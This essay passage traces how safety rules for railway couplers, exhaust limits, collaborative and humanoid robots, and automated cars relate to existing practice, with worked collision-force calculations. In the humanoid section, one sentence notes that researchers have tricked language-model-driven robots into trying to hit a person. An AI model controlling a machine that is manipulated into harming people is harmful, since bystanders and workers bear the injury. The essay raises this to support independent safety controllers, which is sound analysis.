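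Passenger trains had better brakes and couplers quite early. George Westinghouse patented an air brake in 1869, and by 1880 railways had fitted his automatic version to 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars, according to Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad*. The Pennsylvania Railroad made Eli Janney's automatic coupler standard on its passenger cars in 1878, according to an old newspaper item in Utah Digital Newspapers. Freight cars changed more slowly because they travelled over many companies' lines, and a coupler was of little use unless the next car had a matching one.

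The Master Car Builders' Association, a society of the managers who bought and repaired railway cars, put off the coupler question for years. Invention & Technology's *The Strongest Handshake In The World* reports that the association began serious study in 1885, tested some of the better patented designs, and in 1887 adopted Janney's type as its nonbinding standard. Westinghouse clearly won competitive brake trials in 1887 and 1888, according to HowStuffWorks. So before Congress acted, there was a good record on passenger trains, comparative tests, and a voluntary standard that most freight cars did not meet.

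The Safety Appliance Act (U.S. Congress, *An act to promote the safety of employees and travelers upon railroads*) gave railways until 1 January 1898 to fit cars with couplers that joined automatically on impact and could be released without anyone going between the cars. By then, each train also needed enough cars with power brakes for the driver to control its speed. The law did not specify any maker's product. It asked the American Railway Association to set a common coupler height within 90 days, failing which the Interstate Commerce Commission would set one. A railway that had fitted power brakes could refuse cars from one that had not. Railways faced a $100 penalty for each violation, and an injured worker no longer lost his claim merely because he had known that the equipment was illegal.

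The commission extended the deadline to August 1900. Deaths and injuries from coupling fell steeply over the following decade. ASME's account of the Janney coupler credits the law together with decades of development within the industry, which seems right. Automatic couplers were in use before the law, but they spread slowly on freight cars until Congress made them compulsory.

### Why some rules got results sooner

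The coupler law took full effect about two and a half years late. The hydrocarbon limit and positive train control were each five years late, and the nitrogen oxide limit was eighteen years late. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) argues that how a regulator carries out a technology-forcing rule strongly affects what the industry develops. These cases suggest that the state of the technology matters at least as much.

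The exhaust law's limits on the three pollutants can be compared fairly directly because they applied to the same companies and used the same kind of test. Independent firms had built working converters for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide by 1964, but the three-way converter barely existed in 1970. This probably explains much of the gap, though Congress also loosened the nitrogen oxide limit a year after the Volvos had beaten it. In 1990 California required zero-emission vehicles to make up a tenth of carmakers' sales within roughly a decade. Sales were easy to count, but no carmaker had an affordable battery, and the state had to scale the rule back several times. Miller and Solomon still credit it with speeding the arrival of hybrid cars.

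A measurable target and a settled test helped the carmakers, because an engineer could tell within days how far a design was from 0.41 grams. The EPA could also compare competitors' results at its hearings. By contrast, the federal car safety agency ordered carmakers to protect front-seat occupants automatically, by airbags or similar means, from July 1973. A court sent that rule back in 1972, partly because the agency had not specified its crash-test dummy precisely enough. Carmakers began to comply only in the late 1980s. Mashaw and Harfst attribute the agency's retreat from rulemaking largely to defeats in court, and find that when it returned to writing rules, it mostly required wider use of existing technology.

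It also helped that a few large companies made most American cars, while train control involved nearly 100 railways and suppliers. But the number of firms probably mattered less than how much they depended on one another. A car with a converter is cleaner whatever other people drive, so General Motors could go ahead without Chrysler. Positive train control protects a train only when the locomotive and the track have compatible equipment. Couplers also had to be compatible, but the car builders had chosen a common type six years before the 1893 law. The railways still had to develop a common train control system after the 2008 law set the deadline.

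A rule needs a penalty that the government is willing to impose. The appeals court thought the EPA would never use its power to shut down the car industry, and Congress extended the train control deadline in 2015 when railways threatened to stop running trains. The $100 penalty of 1893 was much smaller, but a prosecutor could collect it for one defective railway car without stopping the railway. The 2015 extension was also more practical than the original deadline, because it set intermediate steps that the regulator could check one railway at a time.

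### Whether a prototype counts as practice

In 1970 no organisation met the new exhaust limits in real work, so legislators invented the limits rather than taking them from existing practice. Catalytic converters were already on sale for other machines, such as those used in mines, and California had certified three for cars, but no carmaker sold a car with one. If prototypes counted as practice, one successful car among 500 would be enough to support the claim that rules follow practice. Almost no case could then disprove the claim, because legislators seldom demand something that no engineer has tried.

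The exhaust limits are strong evidence against the broad idea that a safety rule can succeed only after an industry has shown how to meet it. They do not disprove the narrower claim that technical standards form around working practice, because Congress is not a standards body, and it set a number and let the companies find the method.

In his 1973 decision, Ruckelshaus considered separately whether enough models could pass the test, whether the industry could mass-produce them, and whether the equipment would keep working in customers' hands. Testing a prototype can answer the first question, as the Paris trials did for GSM's radio link, but it provides little evidence about the other two. Ruckelshaus planned to answer those by requiring converters in one state for a year before requiring them everywhere.

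He could learn that way because a failed converter let more pollution through but did not harm the people in the car, which drove as before. A train control fault is more dangerous because it can stop a train where it should not stop or leave a driver relying on protection that is not there. Early airbags killed some children in crashes they would otherwise have survived. If a new safety device can injure people when it goes wrong, a regulator needs much better evidence before requiring it, and some of that evidence can come only from use.

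## Industrial robots, collaborative robots and humanoids

Factory robots, like train control systems and airbags, can injure people when they malfunction. For decades manufacturers reduced this risk by keeping people away from the machines, and the first robot standards were based on that practice. Robots that work beside people reached customers several years before there was a detailed standard for them. Walking robots have started work without such a standard, and engineers have not yet agreed on how a walking robot should stop.

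### The fence

General Motors put the first industrial robot to work in 1961, lifting hot castings out of a machine in New Jersey. Robots of that generation were strong and fast and could not detect a person. They could also stand still and then swing round without warning when the next step of the program began. In January 1979 one killed Robert Williams, who had climbed into a storage rack at a Ford casting plant in Michigan to fetch parts.

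Factories put a fence around the whole area a robot could reach, with a gate that cut the power when opened. A technician who went inside to program the robot carried a control box that let it move only slowly, and only while he held down a switch. The American robot industry's trade association turned these precautions into a national standard, R15.06, in 1986, and ISO published the first version of ISO 10218 in 1992. Factories had fenced off dangerous machines long before they used robots, so the drafters had plenty of existing practice to record.

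ISO later split its standard in two, as Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*. Part 1, from 2006, is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2, from 2011, is for integrators, the firms that build robots into production lines. A bare arm counts as "partly completed machinery", because its maker can't know whether the customer will fit it with a suction cup or a welding torch.

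### Robots sold before their standard

In 2008 the Danish company Universal Robots sold its first arm to a customer who ran it without a fence. Such "collaborative" robots are light and rounded, and they stop when they sense a collision. They appealed to small firms that had no room for a fenced cell or needed a worker and a robot to share a task.

Hartmann and colleagues write that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218 did not address collaborative robotics. That is a little too strong, since the later specification takes its definition of collaborative operation from the 2011 text. Universal Robots writes in *New ISO Technical Specification Is Another Positive Step* that the 2011 edition did not cover collaborative robots in detail. One detail integrators needed was how hard a robot may hit somebody.

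German accident insurers supplied the first limits for robot collisions with people. Employers in Germany pay for workplace injuries through statutory insurers, whose umbrella body is the DGUV. According to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, its research institute worked out the limits, published them as recommendations in October 2009 and revised them in February 2011. ISO developed them further in a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, in February 2016. The introduction to that specification, *Robots and robotic devices* (2016), calls collaborative operation "a developing field" and notes that the limit values should change in future editions. ISO also exempted applications designed before the specification came out.

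Like Hartford with boilers, the German insurers paid for the injuries they were trying to prevent. But Hartford had inspected boilers for more than twenty years before it wrote its specifications. Robots that might touch people were too new to have much of an accident record, so the insurers relied on laboratory tests and published research on injuries.

### Four ways of sharing a workspace

ISO/TS 15066 covers four ways for a robot and a person to work together. In a safety-rated monitored stop, the robot holds still while anyone is in the shared space and carries on once they leave. In hand guiding, a worker steers the arm directly. In speed and separation monitoring, scanners measure how far away the nearest person is, and the robot slows down and stops before it can touch them. In power and force limiting, the robot may touch a person, but the force and pressure of the contact must stay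 below set limits.

The fourth method, power and force limiting, is the only one in which a robot moving by itself may touch a person. Designers accept that this will sometimes happen and limit the robot's force so that contact does no harm. Like a fence, the first and third methods keep a moving robot and a person apart. Power and force limiting departed from that approach, and it was the method that needed numerical limits.

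### How hard a robot may hit

The robot must stay within two kinds of limit. A pressure limit protects the skin from edges and corners. A force limit protects deeper tissue from blunt or padded parts, which can press hard without hurting the skin.

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017) explains how the pressure and force limits were set. For pressure, researchers at the University of Mainz pressed a small probe against 29 points on the bodies of 100 volunteers until the feeling of pressure turned into pain. The insurers set the limit for each point at the third quartile of the results, the pressure by which three-quarters of the volunteers had begun to feel pain. For force, the institute evaluated 180 publications and chose values meant to allow at most slight injuries, below the lowest grade on the scale that accident researchers use. Only the pressure limits are pain thresholds measured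 on volunteers, although people often describe the force limits that way too.

Both sets of values assume that the robot has trapped the body part. Tissue can take more in a brief knock, so the limits double when the person is free to recoil, except those for the head and face.

To turn a force limit into a speed limit, engineers treat the collision as two masses with a spring between them. The spring stands for the soft tissue. Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, work through the steps. The robot arrives at speed v and pushes the body part along while the spring shortens. At the moment of greatest squeeze both are moving at the same speed, and the energy that has gone into the spring is ½μv², where μ combines the two masses. A spring pressed with force F holds energy F²/2k. Setting the two equal gives the highest safe speed:

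v = F/√(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_person + 1/m_robot

- v is the speed of the robot relative to the person, in metres per second.
- F is the force limit for that part of the body, in newtons.
- k is the stiffness of that part of the body, in newtons per metre.
- m_person is the mass of the body part that moves when the robot hits it, in kilograms.
- m_robot is the robot's effective mass, which the specification estimates as half the mass of its moving parts plus whatever it is carrying.
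- μ is the reduced mass, which is always smaller than either of the two masses.

A robot with 20 kilograms of moving parts and an empty gripper has an effective mass of 10 kilograms. For a hand, the specification's body table, reproduced in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023), lists a mass of 0.6 kilograms, a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and a force limit of 140 newtons, which doubles to 280 for a brief knock. The reduced mass μ is given by 1/μ = 1/0.6 + 1/10, so μ is about 0.57 kilograms. The maximum speed is then v = 280/√(0.57 × 75,000), or about 1.4 metres per second, an ordinary walking pace.

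Other parts of the body give very different answers for the same robot:

| Body part | Force limit for a brief knock (N) | Stiffness (N/mm) | Mass (kg) | Highest speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand and fingers | 280 | 75 | 0.6 | 1.36 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 320 | 40 | 2 | 1.24 |
| Chest | 280 | 25 | 40 | 0.63 |
| Face | 65 | 75 | 4.4 | 0.14 |

A hand is light and moves when hit, while a chest hardly moves and so absorbs more of the blow. DGUV wants workplaces laid out to keep the robot away from people's heads altogether.

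### Where the calculation goes wrong

The hand in the example was free to move. If it is resting on a table when the robot comes down on it, it cannot recoil, so it behaves as if its mass were infinite. Then μ is simply the robot's 10 kilograms, the limit goes back to 140 newtons, and the highest speed falls to 0.16 metres per second, about an eighth of the earlier figure. Zanella and colleagues point out that the specification lowers the force limit for trapped body parts but does not change the masses in the formula. Following it literally would give 0.68 metres per second, about four times too fast. This gap is serious because, according to DGUV, trapped hands and forearms determine the design in most cases.

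DGUV tells integrators to fix the measuring device in place even for free knocks, so that results are repeatable. By the same formula, a robot moving at 1.36 metres per second would hit a fixed device with nearly 1,200 newtons, more than four times the limit, and would have to slow to 0.32 metres per second to pass. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) uses the same 280 newtons for a hand but takes 5.3 kilograms, the mass of the measuring device, as the mass that moves, which gives a limit of 0.55 metres per second for our robot. Engineers could therefore calculate three different speed limits for the same knock on the same hand, the highest more than four times the lowest.

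Svarny, Rozlivek and colleagues (2020), in *3D Collision-Force-Map for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, compared the formula with real impacts. They drove two commercial collaborative robots into a measuring device, more than 400 times each, at 0.20 to 0.40 metres per second. The force varied by more than 100 per cent depending on where in the workspace the impact occurred, and it tended to be greatest near the base and at low heights. The formula uses one effective mass for the whole workspace, so it was too strict in some places and too lenient in others. They recommend measuring the forces at a limited number of points and fitting a curve to them.

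Sharp objects also lower the permitted speed. The pressure limit for the back of the hand is about 190 newtons per square centimetre, or 380 in a brief knock. A corner that touches only a fifth of a square centimetre reaches the higher limit at 76 newtons, which reduces the permitted speed for contact with a free hand from 1.36 to 0.37 metres per second. Roberta Nelson Shea, who handles technical compliance at Universal Robots, asked in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification* whether a weak robot is acceptable if its job is to handle a knife. It isn't acceptable without further protection, however softly the arm moves.

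### What the 2025 revision absorbed

ISO revised both parts of ISO 10218 in 2025. Zanella and colleagues report that Part 2 adopted the contact limits and the methods for applying them unchanged, as its Annex M. ISO had expected the values to evolve, and the German insurers had since paid for impact tests on volunteers to check their estimates, but those results will have to wait for a later edition. The revised standard also no longer calls a robot itself collaborative. It uses the term only for an application, meaning a particular robot with a particular tool doing a particular job, so a robot holding a knife doesn't count as collaborative just because its arm is safe to touch.

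Hartmann and colleagues list the other changes. The new Part 1 defines 81 terms, up from 38. It has requirements for cyber security, a classification of robots, more detailed rules on safety-related controls, and an explicit duty to consider foreseeable misuse. It also excludes more types of robots and applications, including robots that serve the public, household robots and applications on mobile platforms.

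The case of collaborative robots largely fits the claim that standards follow practice. The robots were in use, and insurers had published limits for them, several years before ISO/TS 15066 appeared in 2016, and its limits took another nine years to enter the main standard. But the limits came from laboratory studies and published research. By 2016 firms had shown in real work that robots could run profitably without fences, but not that 280 newtons was the right force limit.

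### Functional safety

Functional safety matters a great deal for collaborative robots because they are only as safe as the controls that keep them within their limits. Engineers split each safety function into detection, evaluation and reaction. For example, a light curtain detects that somebody has reached through it, a safety controller processes the signal and triggers a stop, and a pair of heavy-duty switches cuts power to the motors.

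ISO 13849-1, the usual standard for machinery, grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to e, based mainly on how likely the function is to fail dangerously in any hour. DGUV asks for level d on collaborative robots, which means less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. It also asks for a design in which no single fault disables the protection. Good equipment fails far less often than level d allows. In a Siemens reference example, the evaluation stage has three components with dangerous failure rates of 2, 1 and 2 per billion hours, for a total of 5 per billion, or one in 200 million hours.

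These calculations work for parts that break or wear out, such as switches and circuit boards. Software does not wear out, and a mistake in it is in every copy from the first day, so the standards control how people write it. Engineers write down what the safety function must do, write code to do it, then check the code against each requirement and test it.

### Why learned components do not fit

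A learned component breaks this chain at the first step. Suppose a camera system has to stop the robot whenever a hand comes near. Engineers cannot turn "detect a hand" into a precise requirement, because nobody can write out which patterns of pixels are hands when a hand may be gloved, greasy or half hidden behind a part. Instead they train a network on examples, which replace the specification, and nobody can check whether the examples are complete. A reviewer cannot point to the line of code that recognises gloves. The network may give a confident wrong answer when the input is unlike its training data, even if all the hardware works, so the failure rates of the components do not show how often the system will fail.

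Testing cannot easily fill the gap. A system would have to run for about three million hours without a failure, under conditions like those of actual use, for testing alone to give 95 per cent confidence that it fails less than once in a million hours. That would take one robot more than 340 years. A thousand robots could do it in about four months, but retraining the network would put much of that evidence in doubt.

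The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) concludes that existing risk management techniques may not be sufficient when a safety system uses machine learning. It suggests independent reporting of crashes and near misses, and continued checks after a system goes into service. Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, add that current robot rules are poorly suited to machines that keep learning after they are sold, because a robot may behave differently a year after an inspector approves it.

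In early 2024, ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on using AI in safety functions. A technical report can describe problems and options but cannot set requirements. This one sorts AI components by whether the existing functional safety standards could cover them fully, only with extra measures, or not at all. The follow-up, TS 22440, is meant to contain requirements and ways of validating them. A joint working group formed in late 2023 to write it, and it was still a draft when the National Academies reported. Like the 2016 document on collaborative robots, it will be a technical specification, not a full standard.

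### When cutting the power is dangerous

A more basic problem with walking robots is that cutting the power, the safe response to trouble on nearly every other machine, does not stop them safely. A humanoid robot that loses power falls over, and a full-size one can weigh as much as an adult. To stop safely, it has to keep balancing, so its motors, sensors and balancing software must all keep working during the emergency.

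Ding, Cui and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). They work for Siemens, which makes safety controllers, and they built a work cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres to find out how much of the usual safety equipment still applies. In it, a Unitree G1, a humanoid sold widely to researchers, walked between two stations along a conveyor and moved a one-inch cube. A safety controller received signals from a light curtain on the open side and from an emergency stop button, and sent a stop command to the robot by radio. If the radio link failed, the robot was to stand still, and nothing could restart until a person had reset the system.

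Engineers can use established methods to rate everything up to the point where the command leaves the controller, and Ding and colleagues judge equipment of this kind capable of performance level e. Engineers cannot rate what happens after that, because the computer on the robot that receives the command is not built for safety functions and the balancing software is proprietary. Nobody knows how often that software would fail to bring the robot to a stable stand, so it has no performance level. In the Siemens reference example, the same stage consists of two switches that cut the power, which are easy to rate.

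It is unclear what kind of stop the robot's halt is. Machine standards distinguish a stop that cuts power at once (category 0), a controlled stop that cuts power at the end (category 1) and a controlled stop that leaves power on (category 2). Ding and colleagues tentatively compare the halt to category 1, but category 2 looks closer because the robot needs power to stay standing.

Stopping also takes time, particularly if the robot has one foot in the air. Suppose it needs a second to reach a stable stand after somebody breaks the light curtain. Safety engineers assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second, so the curtain would have to be at least 1.6 metres from the robot, which is more than the width of this cell. Other researchers are training networks to predict continuously whether a humanoid can still stop safely, and to intervene while it still can. This may reduce falls, but the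 networks only estimate the probability of a safe stop, and they add a second learned component whose reliability somebody would have to establish.

### Whether there is anything to ratify

As of August 2026, industrial humanoids had no dedicated safety standard, according to Ding and colleagues. ISO's robot committee is preparing one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that have to balance actively. Companies that build such robots, including Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics, have helped draft it.

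The drafters have few real uses of humanoids to draw on. Agility's Digit started paid work in 2024, carrying plastic boxes in a warehouse near Atlanta, and Figure's robots have loaded metal parts at a BMW plant in South Carolina. Digit's warehouse job probably counts as existing practice, but the robot at first worked in an area that people stayed out of, so the job is better evidence about keeping robots and people apart than about humanoids working near people. The companies publish their own figures on hours worked and parts moved, and outsiders have no good way to check them or to find out how often the robots fell. On the definitions used for these cases, no credible practice yet exists for humanoids that share space with people.

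ISO has had a standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, since 2014, but Winfield and Studley (2023) observe in *On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* that nobody oversees the use of such robots in private homes or investigates accidents there. General product safety law still applies to what a shop may sell, but without investigations, homes will not soon produce a record from which a standards committee could learn.

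The closest thing to a credible safety practice for learned robots is to leave the learned part out of the safety argument. A network chooses how the arm should move, and a separate, conventional safety controller limits its speed, force and reach and stops it when somebody comes too close. The limits still hold if the network makes a mistake or if somebody tricks it into trying to hit a person, as researchers have done with robots that run on language models. Ding and colleagues apply the same principle to a laser sensor that stops their robot short of obstacles. They do not count the sensor in the safety assessment because they have not established how reliable it is.

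For fixed arms, running learned software within limits enforced by a safety controller is already close to ordinary practice. The speed, force and position limits that DGUV asks for are the same whether a person or a machine wrote the program, and warehouses have for years used learned vision to decide where an arm should grip a parcel. Established manufacturers make the safety controllers, and independent laboratories test them. A committee could reasonably write this arrangement into a standard.

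One of the arrangement's two weak points is that on a walking robot, the conventional layer can signal a stop but cannot carry it out, because stopping depends on the balancing software. For that last step, a committee could at most set a required result, such as the longest time the robot may take to reach a stable stand and how often it may fall, and let makers choose the method. Congress did the same with exhaust limits, but here a failure can injure somebody.

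The other weak point, which fixed arms share, is that force limits are set for one application. An integrator sets them after working out which tool the robot will hold and which parts of the body it might touch. DGUV expects inspectors to reconsider the contact forces after a change of program or parts. The selling point of a general-purpose robot is that a worker can give it a new job by telling it what to do, perhaps several times a day. Each new job may involve a different object, and a force limit that is safe for a cardboard box is not safe for a knife. Either somebody assesses each job in advance, which removes much of the advantage, or the robot has to recognise dangerous objects, which makes the learned component part of the safety function again.

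## Automated cars

On a factory robot, a conventional controller can keep the machine within safe limits whatever its learned software outputs. This is harder in a car, because a controller meant to stop the car from hitting a cyclist needs the cyclist's position, which it usually gets from learned software. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) uses self-driving cars as its main example of this problem.

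Carmakers have responded by writing safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Waymo, Google's sister company and the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, was carrying a few passengers without a driver in 2019. The first standard on safety cases for driverless cars appeared in 2020, and governments adopted the first global rule requiring safety cases in 2026. The rule seems to follow practice only in part, because companies were already doing some, but not all, of what it requires.

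Engineers grade automation by level. At Level 2, the driver must keep watching the road. At Level 3, the driver can look away but must take over when the car signals. At Level 4, the car needs no driver within set limits, such as one city in good weather. The rules on automated driving concern Level 3 and above.

### How a safety case works

A safety case has three parts: claims about the system, evidence such as test results, and an argument that connects them. The argument divides a large claim into smaller ones until evidence can settle each of them. For example, American drivers must stop for a school bus that is showing its red lights, and a company might argue as follows:

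- *Claim.* Everywhere in its operating area, the car stops for a school bus showing its red lights and stays there until they go off.
- *Argument.* The claim holds if three smaller ones do. The car recognises the lights from at least 60 metres away, it can stop within 60 metres, and engineers have tested it in the situations it will meet, such as a bus half hidden behind a truck.
- *Evidence.* At 35 miles per hour, a car that reacts in half a second and then slows by 3 metres per second every second needs about 49 metres to stop, and track tests confirm this. In 600 recorded approaches, the software recognised the lights every time. A list drawn from maps, traffic law and driving logs gives the result for each situation.

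The evidence on braking is strong, but the evidence on recognition is weaker than it looks. After 600 approaches without a miss, engineers can be 95 per cent confident only that the software misses fewer than one bus in 200. If the company's cars meet 1,000 stopped buses a week, they could drive past up to five of them. The last of the smaller claims is the hardest to support because nobody can prove that the list of situations is complete. Waymo's cars have repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

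Safety cases come from industries where one accident can kill many people. British nuclear operators had to justify their plants in writing to get a licence. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and after a public inquiry the government required every offshore operator to submit a safety case and have the regulator accept it before running a platform. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) traces the definition of a safety case now used for cars to a British military standard, Def Stan 00-56.

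Companies need a safety argument as well as tests because, as with learned components in robots, testing alone would take too long. American drivers kill slightly more than ten people per billion miles. A company's cars would have to drive 300 million miles without a death for it to be 95 per cent confident that they kill fewer than ten people per billion miles.

Bloomfield and Rushby explain how an argument for a system's safety can reduce the testing it needs. If all that is known about a system is that it has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has about an even chance of running another 1,000 without failure. But if engineers already had good reason to be 95 per cent confident that it contained no dangerous faults, the same test would support a prediction of about 10,000 hours. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that this may not work for learned components, because nobody understands their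 workings well enough to have that confidence before testing.

### What companies did first

Google began testing automated cars on public roads in 2009, with a trained driver ready to take over. When a driver took over, engineers could replay the situation in simulation and vary it, for instance by making a pedestrian step out sooner. They staged dangerous situations on closed tracks. They also limited where the cars could go, and engineers call these limits the operational design domain. Waymo started its driverless service in suburbs of Phoenix, which have wide roads and little rain, and opened it to the public in October 2020.

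Companies published safety arguments later, partly because the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) invited them in 2017 to publish voluntary safety assessments. Waymo released its first safety report that October. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona, while its test driver was not watching the road. Uber then reviewed its methods and wrote a new safety approach, which *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) describes as a result of the accident. FiveAI, a British start-up, also published a proposed basis for certifying automated cars.

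Such reports let outsiders see how a company reasons. They seldom include enough test data for anyone else to check the conclusion.

### ISO 21448 and UL 4600

The car industry already had a standard for functional safety, ISO 26262, which deals with faults such as a failed sensor or a software error. But an automated car can be dangerous even when nothing has broken. In 2016 a Tesla in Florida, running on its driver-assistance system, drove under a white trailer crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA found no defect, since the system had not been designed to handle crossing traffic reliably.

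ISO 21448 covers harm that a system could cause even when it works correctly. Engineers list situations where this could happen, change the design or limit where the car may drive, and then search for situations they had not thought of. ISO published the document in 2019 as a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full standard, and then as a full standard in 2022. According to *Validation Frameworks for Self-Driving Vehicles* (2020), the first version was designed for cars that a person supervises.

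UL 4600 was the first standard written for cars without a driver. Underwriters Laboratories, an American product-safety organisation, developed it with Edge Case Research, a small company specialising in autonomous-system safety, and published it in April 2020. It lists what a safety case must cover, but does not set a pass mark or prescribe how a car should drive. According to *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021), a company must report how often its software misses real objects and how often it detects objects that are not there. The company decides how to measure these rates and argues that they are good enough.

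UL 4600 took a method that other industries had used for decades and applied it to cars. Uber and FiveAI had set out their approaches while it was still a draft, but no carmaker had a record of results from working to the standard's whole list, so the method was credible in offshore oil and nuclear power before it was credible in cars. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes UL 4600 as a suggested standard that leaves the design process open.

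Several later documents are closer to what carmakers were already doing. In 2019 a group of manufacturers and suppliers published *Safety First for Automated Driving*, a summary of their methods, and ISO turned it into a technical report, TR 4804, the following year. *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes two more from 2022. ISO 34502 sets out how to test a car in a range of traffic scenarios. IEEE 2846 covers the assumptions used in a car's software about other road users, such as how hard the car in front might brake. ISO added a publicly available specification on AI in road vehicles, PAS 8800, in December 2024.

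### The UN regulations

In June 2020 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted Regulation 157, the first binding international rule on automated cars. It covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane in slow motorway traffic. No company was selling such a car when the drafting began. Honda and Mercedes-Benz later did, but only a handful of models followed, and Mercedes has since replaced its system with a Level 2 one, as Infobae's *Carros autónomos podrían ser identificados por el color de su luz* (2026) reports. Like OSI, Regulation 157 was an anticipatory standard with official backing and few users.

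The same forum adopted a much broader rule on 24 June 2026, in two votes because governments belong to two separate treaties. Under the 1958 treaty, the rule is UN Regulation 185, and a car approved in one member country can be sold in the others without further checks. Under the 1998 treaty, which includes the United States and China, it is a global technical regulation, and each country decides how to put it into its own law. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the forum's working-party secretary, Francois Guichard, expects the rule to enter into force in January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave "roughly one month", but the later date fits the usual waiting period for UN Regulations. At the end of 2026, therefore, governments probably could not yet approve cars under Regulation 185.

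Manufacturers must submit a safety case and combine simulation, track tests and road tests. They must also run an audited safety management system (company procedures for finding and dealing with risks) and report problems once the cars are in use. The car must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft contains no numerical thresholds. Under one provision, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", but the provision does not specify how to test this.

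Drafting of the rule began only around 2021, when Waymo was already running a public driverless service. Driverless taxis were by then existing practice in a few places, but their record was too short to make that practice credible. Officials have nonetheless described the rule as running ahead of the industry. In 2024 Guichard said that settling rules first was in line with earlier advances in motoring, according to Highways News' *Autonomous car rules advancing faster than the vehicles themselves, says the UN*.

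Most of the detail about evidence came even later. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) shows that officials were still drafting guidance on what evidence to accept when the forum voted.

### National rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 similarly aims for automated cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. A company must take legal responsibility for how an authorised car drives. Britain does not yet have a working system of approvals, and the government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

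California has had binding rules for longer. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has issued permits for testing with a driver since 2014 and for cars without one since 2018. Companies must describe where and in what conditions their cars will operate, and report collisions and how often test drivers take over. A separate state commission licenses paid rides. In 2025 the department proposed requiring a safety case as well.

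The United States has no federal standard for how an automated car must drive. Since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes. In July 2026 its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the agency would develop tests of driving behaviour and hoped to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. American law requires vehicle standards to be objective, which is partly why the airbag rule failed in court. This is one reason Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its regulations.

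The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would require manufacturers to write a safety case. A subcommittee approved it 12 to 11 in February 2026, and it is awaiting the full committee, according to the tracking site CongressDocket.

A proposed federal rule on car lights is a small example of a rule that follows trials. Companies had tried their own written signs, sounds and lights to show that a car was driving itself. In October 2026 NHTSA proposed a common specification for optional cyan lamps. Infobae reports that the agency drew on an industry standard and on tests by Mercedes, which ran five cars with turquoise lights in California between 2023 and 2025. The agency was accepting comments until 26 November, according to Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles*.

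China helped write the global rule and supplied data from its own trials and services. It is also preparing a mandatory national standard for Levels 3 and 4, with more detailed technical requirements and more training for users, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). 王's *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026) reported in June that the standard had been drafted and was going through approval. The national standard will include standard test scenarios, which the global rule leaves out.

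The main legal requirements had different origins:

| Requirement | Where | Did companies do it first? |
|---|---|---|
| Define where and when the car may drive | UN, California | Yes, in their early road trials |
| Combine simulation, track and road tests | UN | Yes |
| Write a safety case | UN; proposed in the US House | Partly. A few firms had published their approach, but the method came from other industries |
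| Run an audited safety management system | UN | Partly. Aviation had long used such systems, but independent audits were not general practice among carmakers |
| Record data for the authorities | UN | Partly. Companies kept detailed logs, but not in a common format that officials could read |
| Report crashes to a regulator | UN, California, US federal order | No, regulators required it |
| Match a competent and careful driver | UN, Britain | No, regulators chose this test |
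| Train users to prevent misuse | China, in draft | Partly. Some makers gave instructions, but there was no common requirement |

### The crash record

Waymo has the best published record. In a peer-reviewed 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company, compared its crash rates with those of human drivers. The paper covered 56.7 million driverless miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. They took Waymo's crashes from reports that companies must file with NHTSA. The human baseline was the rate of police-reported crashes in the same areas, adjusted for unreported crashes.

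The largest improvement was in collisions with other vehicles at junctions. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 96 per cent fewer that caused an injury (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent) and 91 per cent fewer that set off an airbag (76 to 98 per cent). None of the eleven types of crash was significantly more common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers.

The evidence is weaker for the worst crashes because they are rare. Suppose a fleet has two serious-injury crashes where human drivers would have had thirteen. That is 85 per cent fewer, but chance has a large effect on counts this small, so the true reduction could be anywhere from about 44 to 98 per cent. Human drivers would be expected to kill fewer than one person in 56.7 million miles, so a record of that length is hardly enough to tell whether automated cars prevent deaths.

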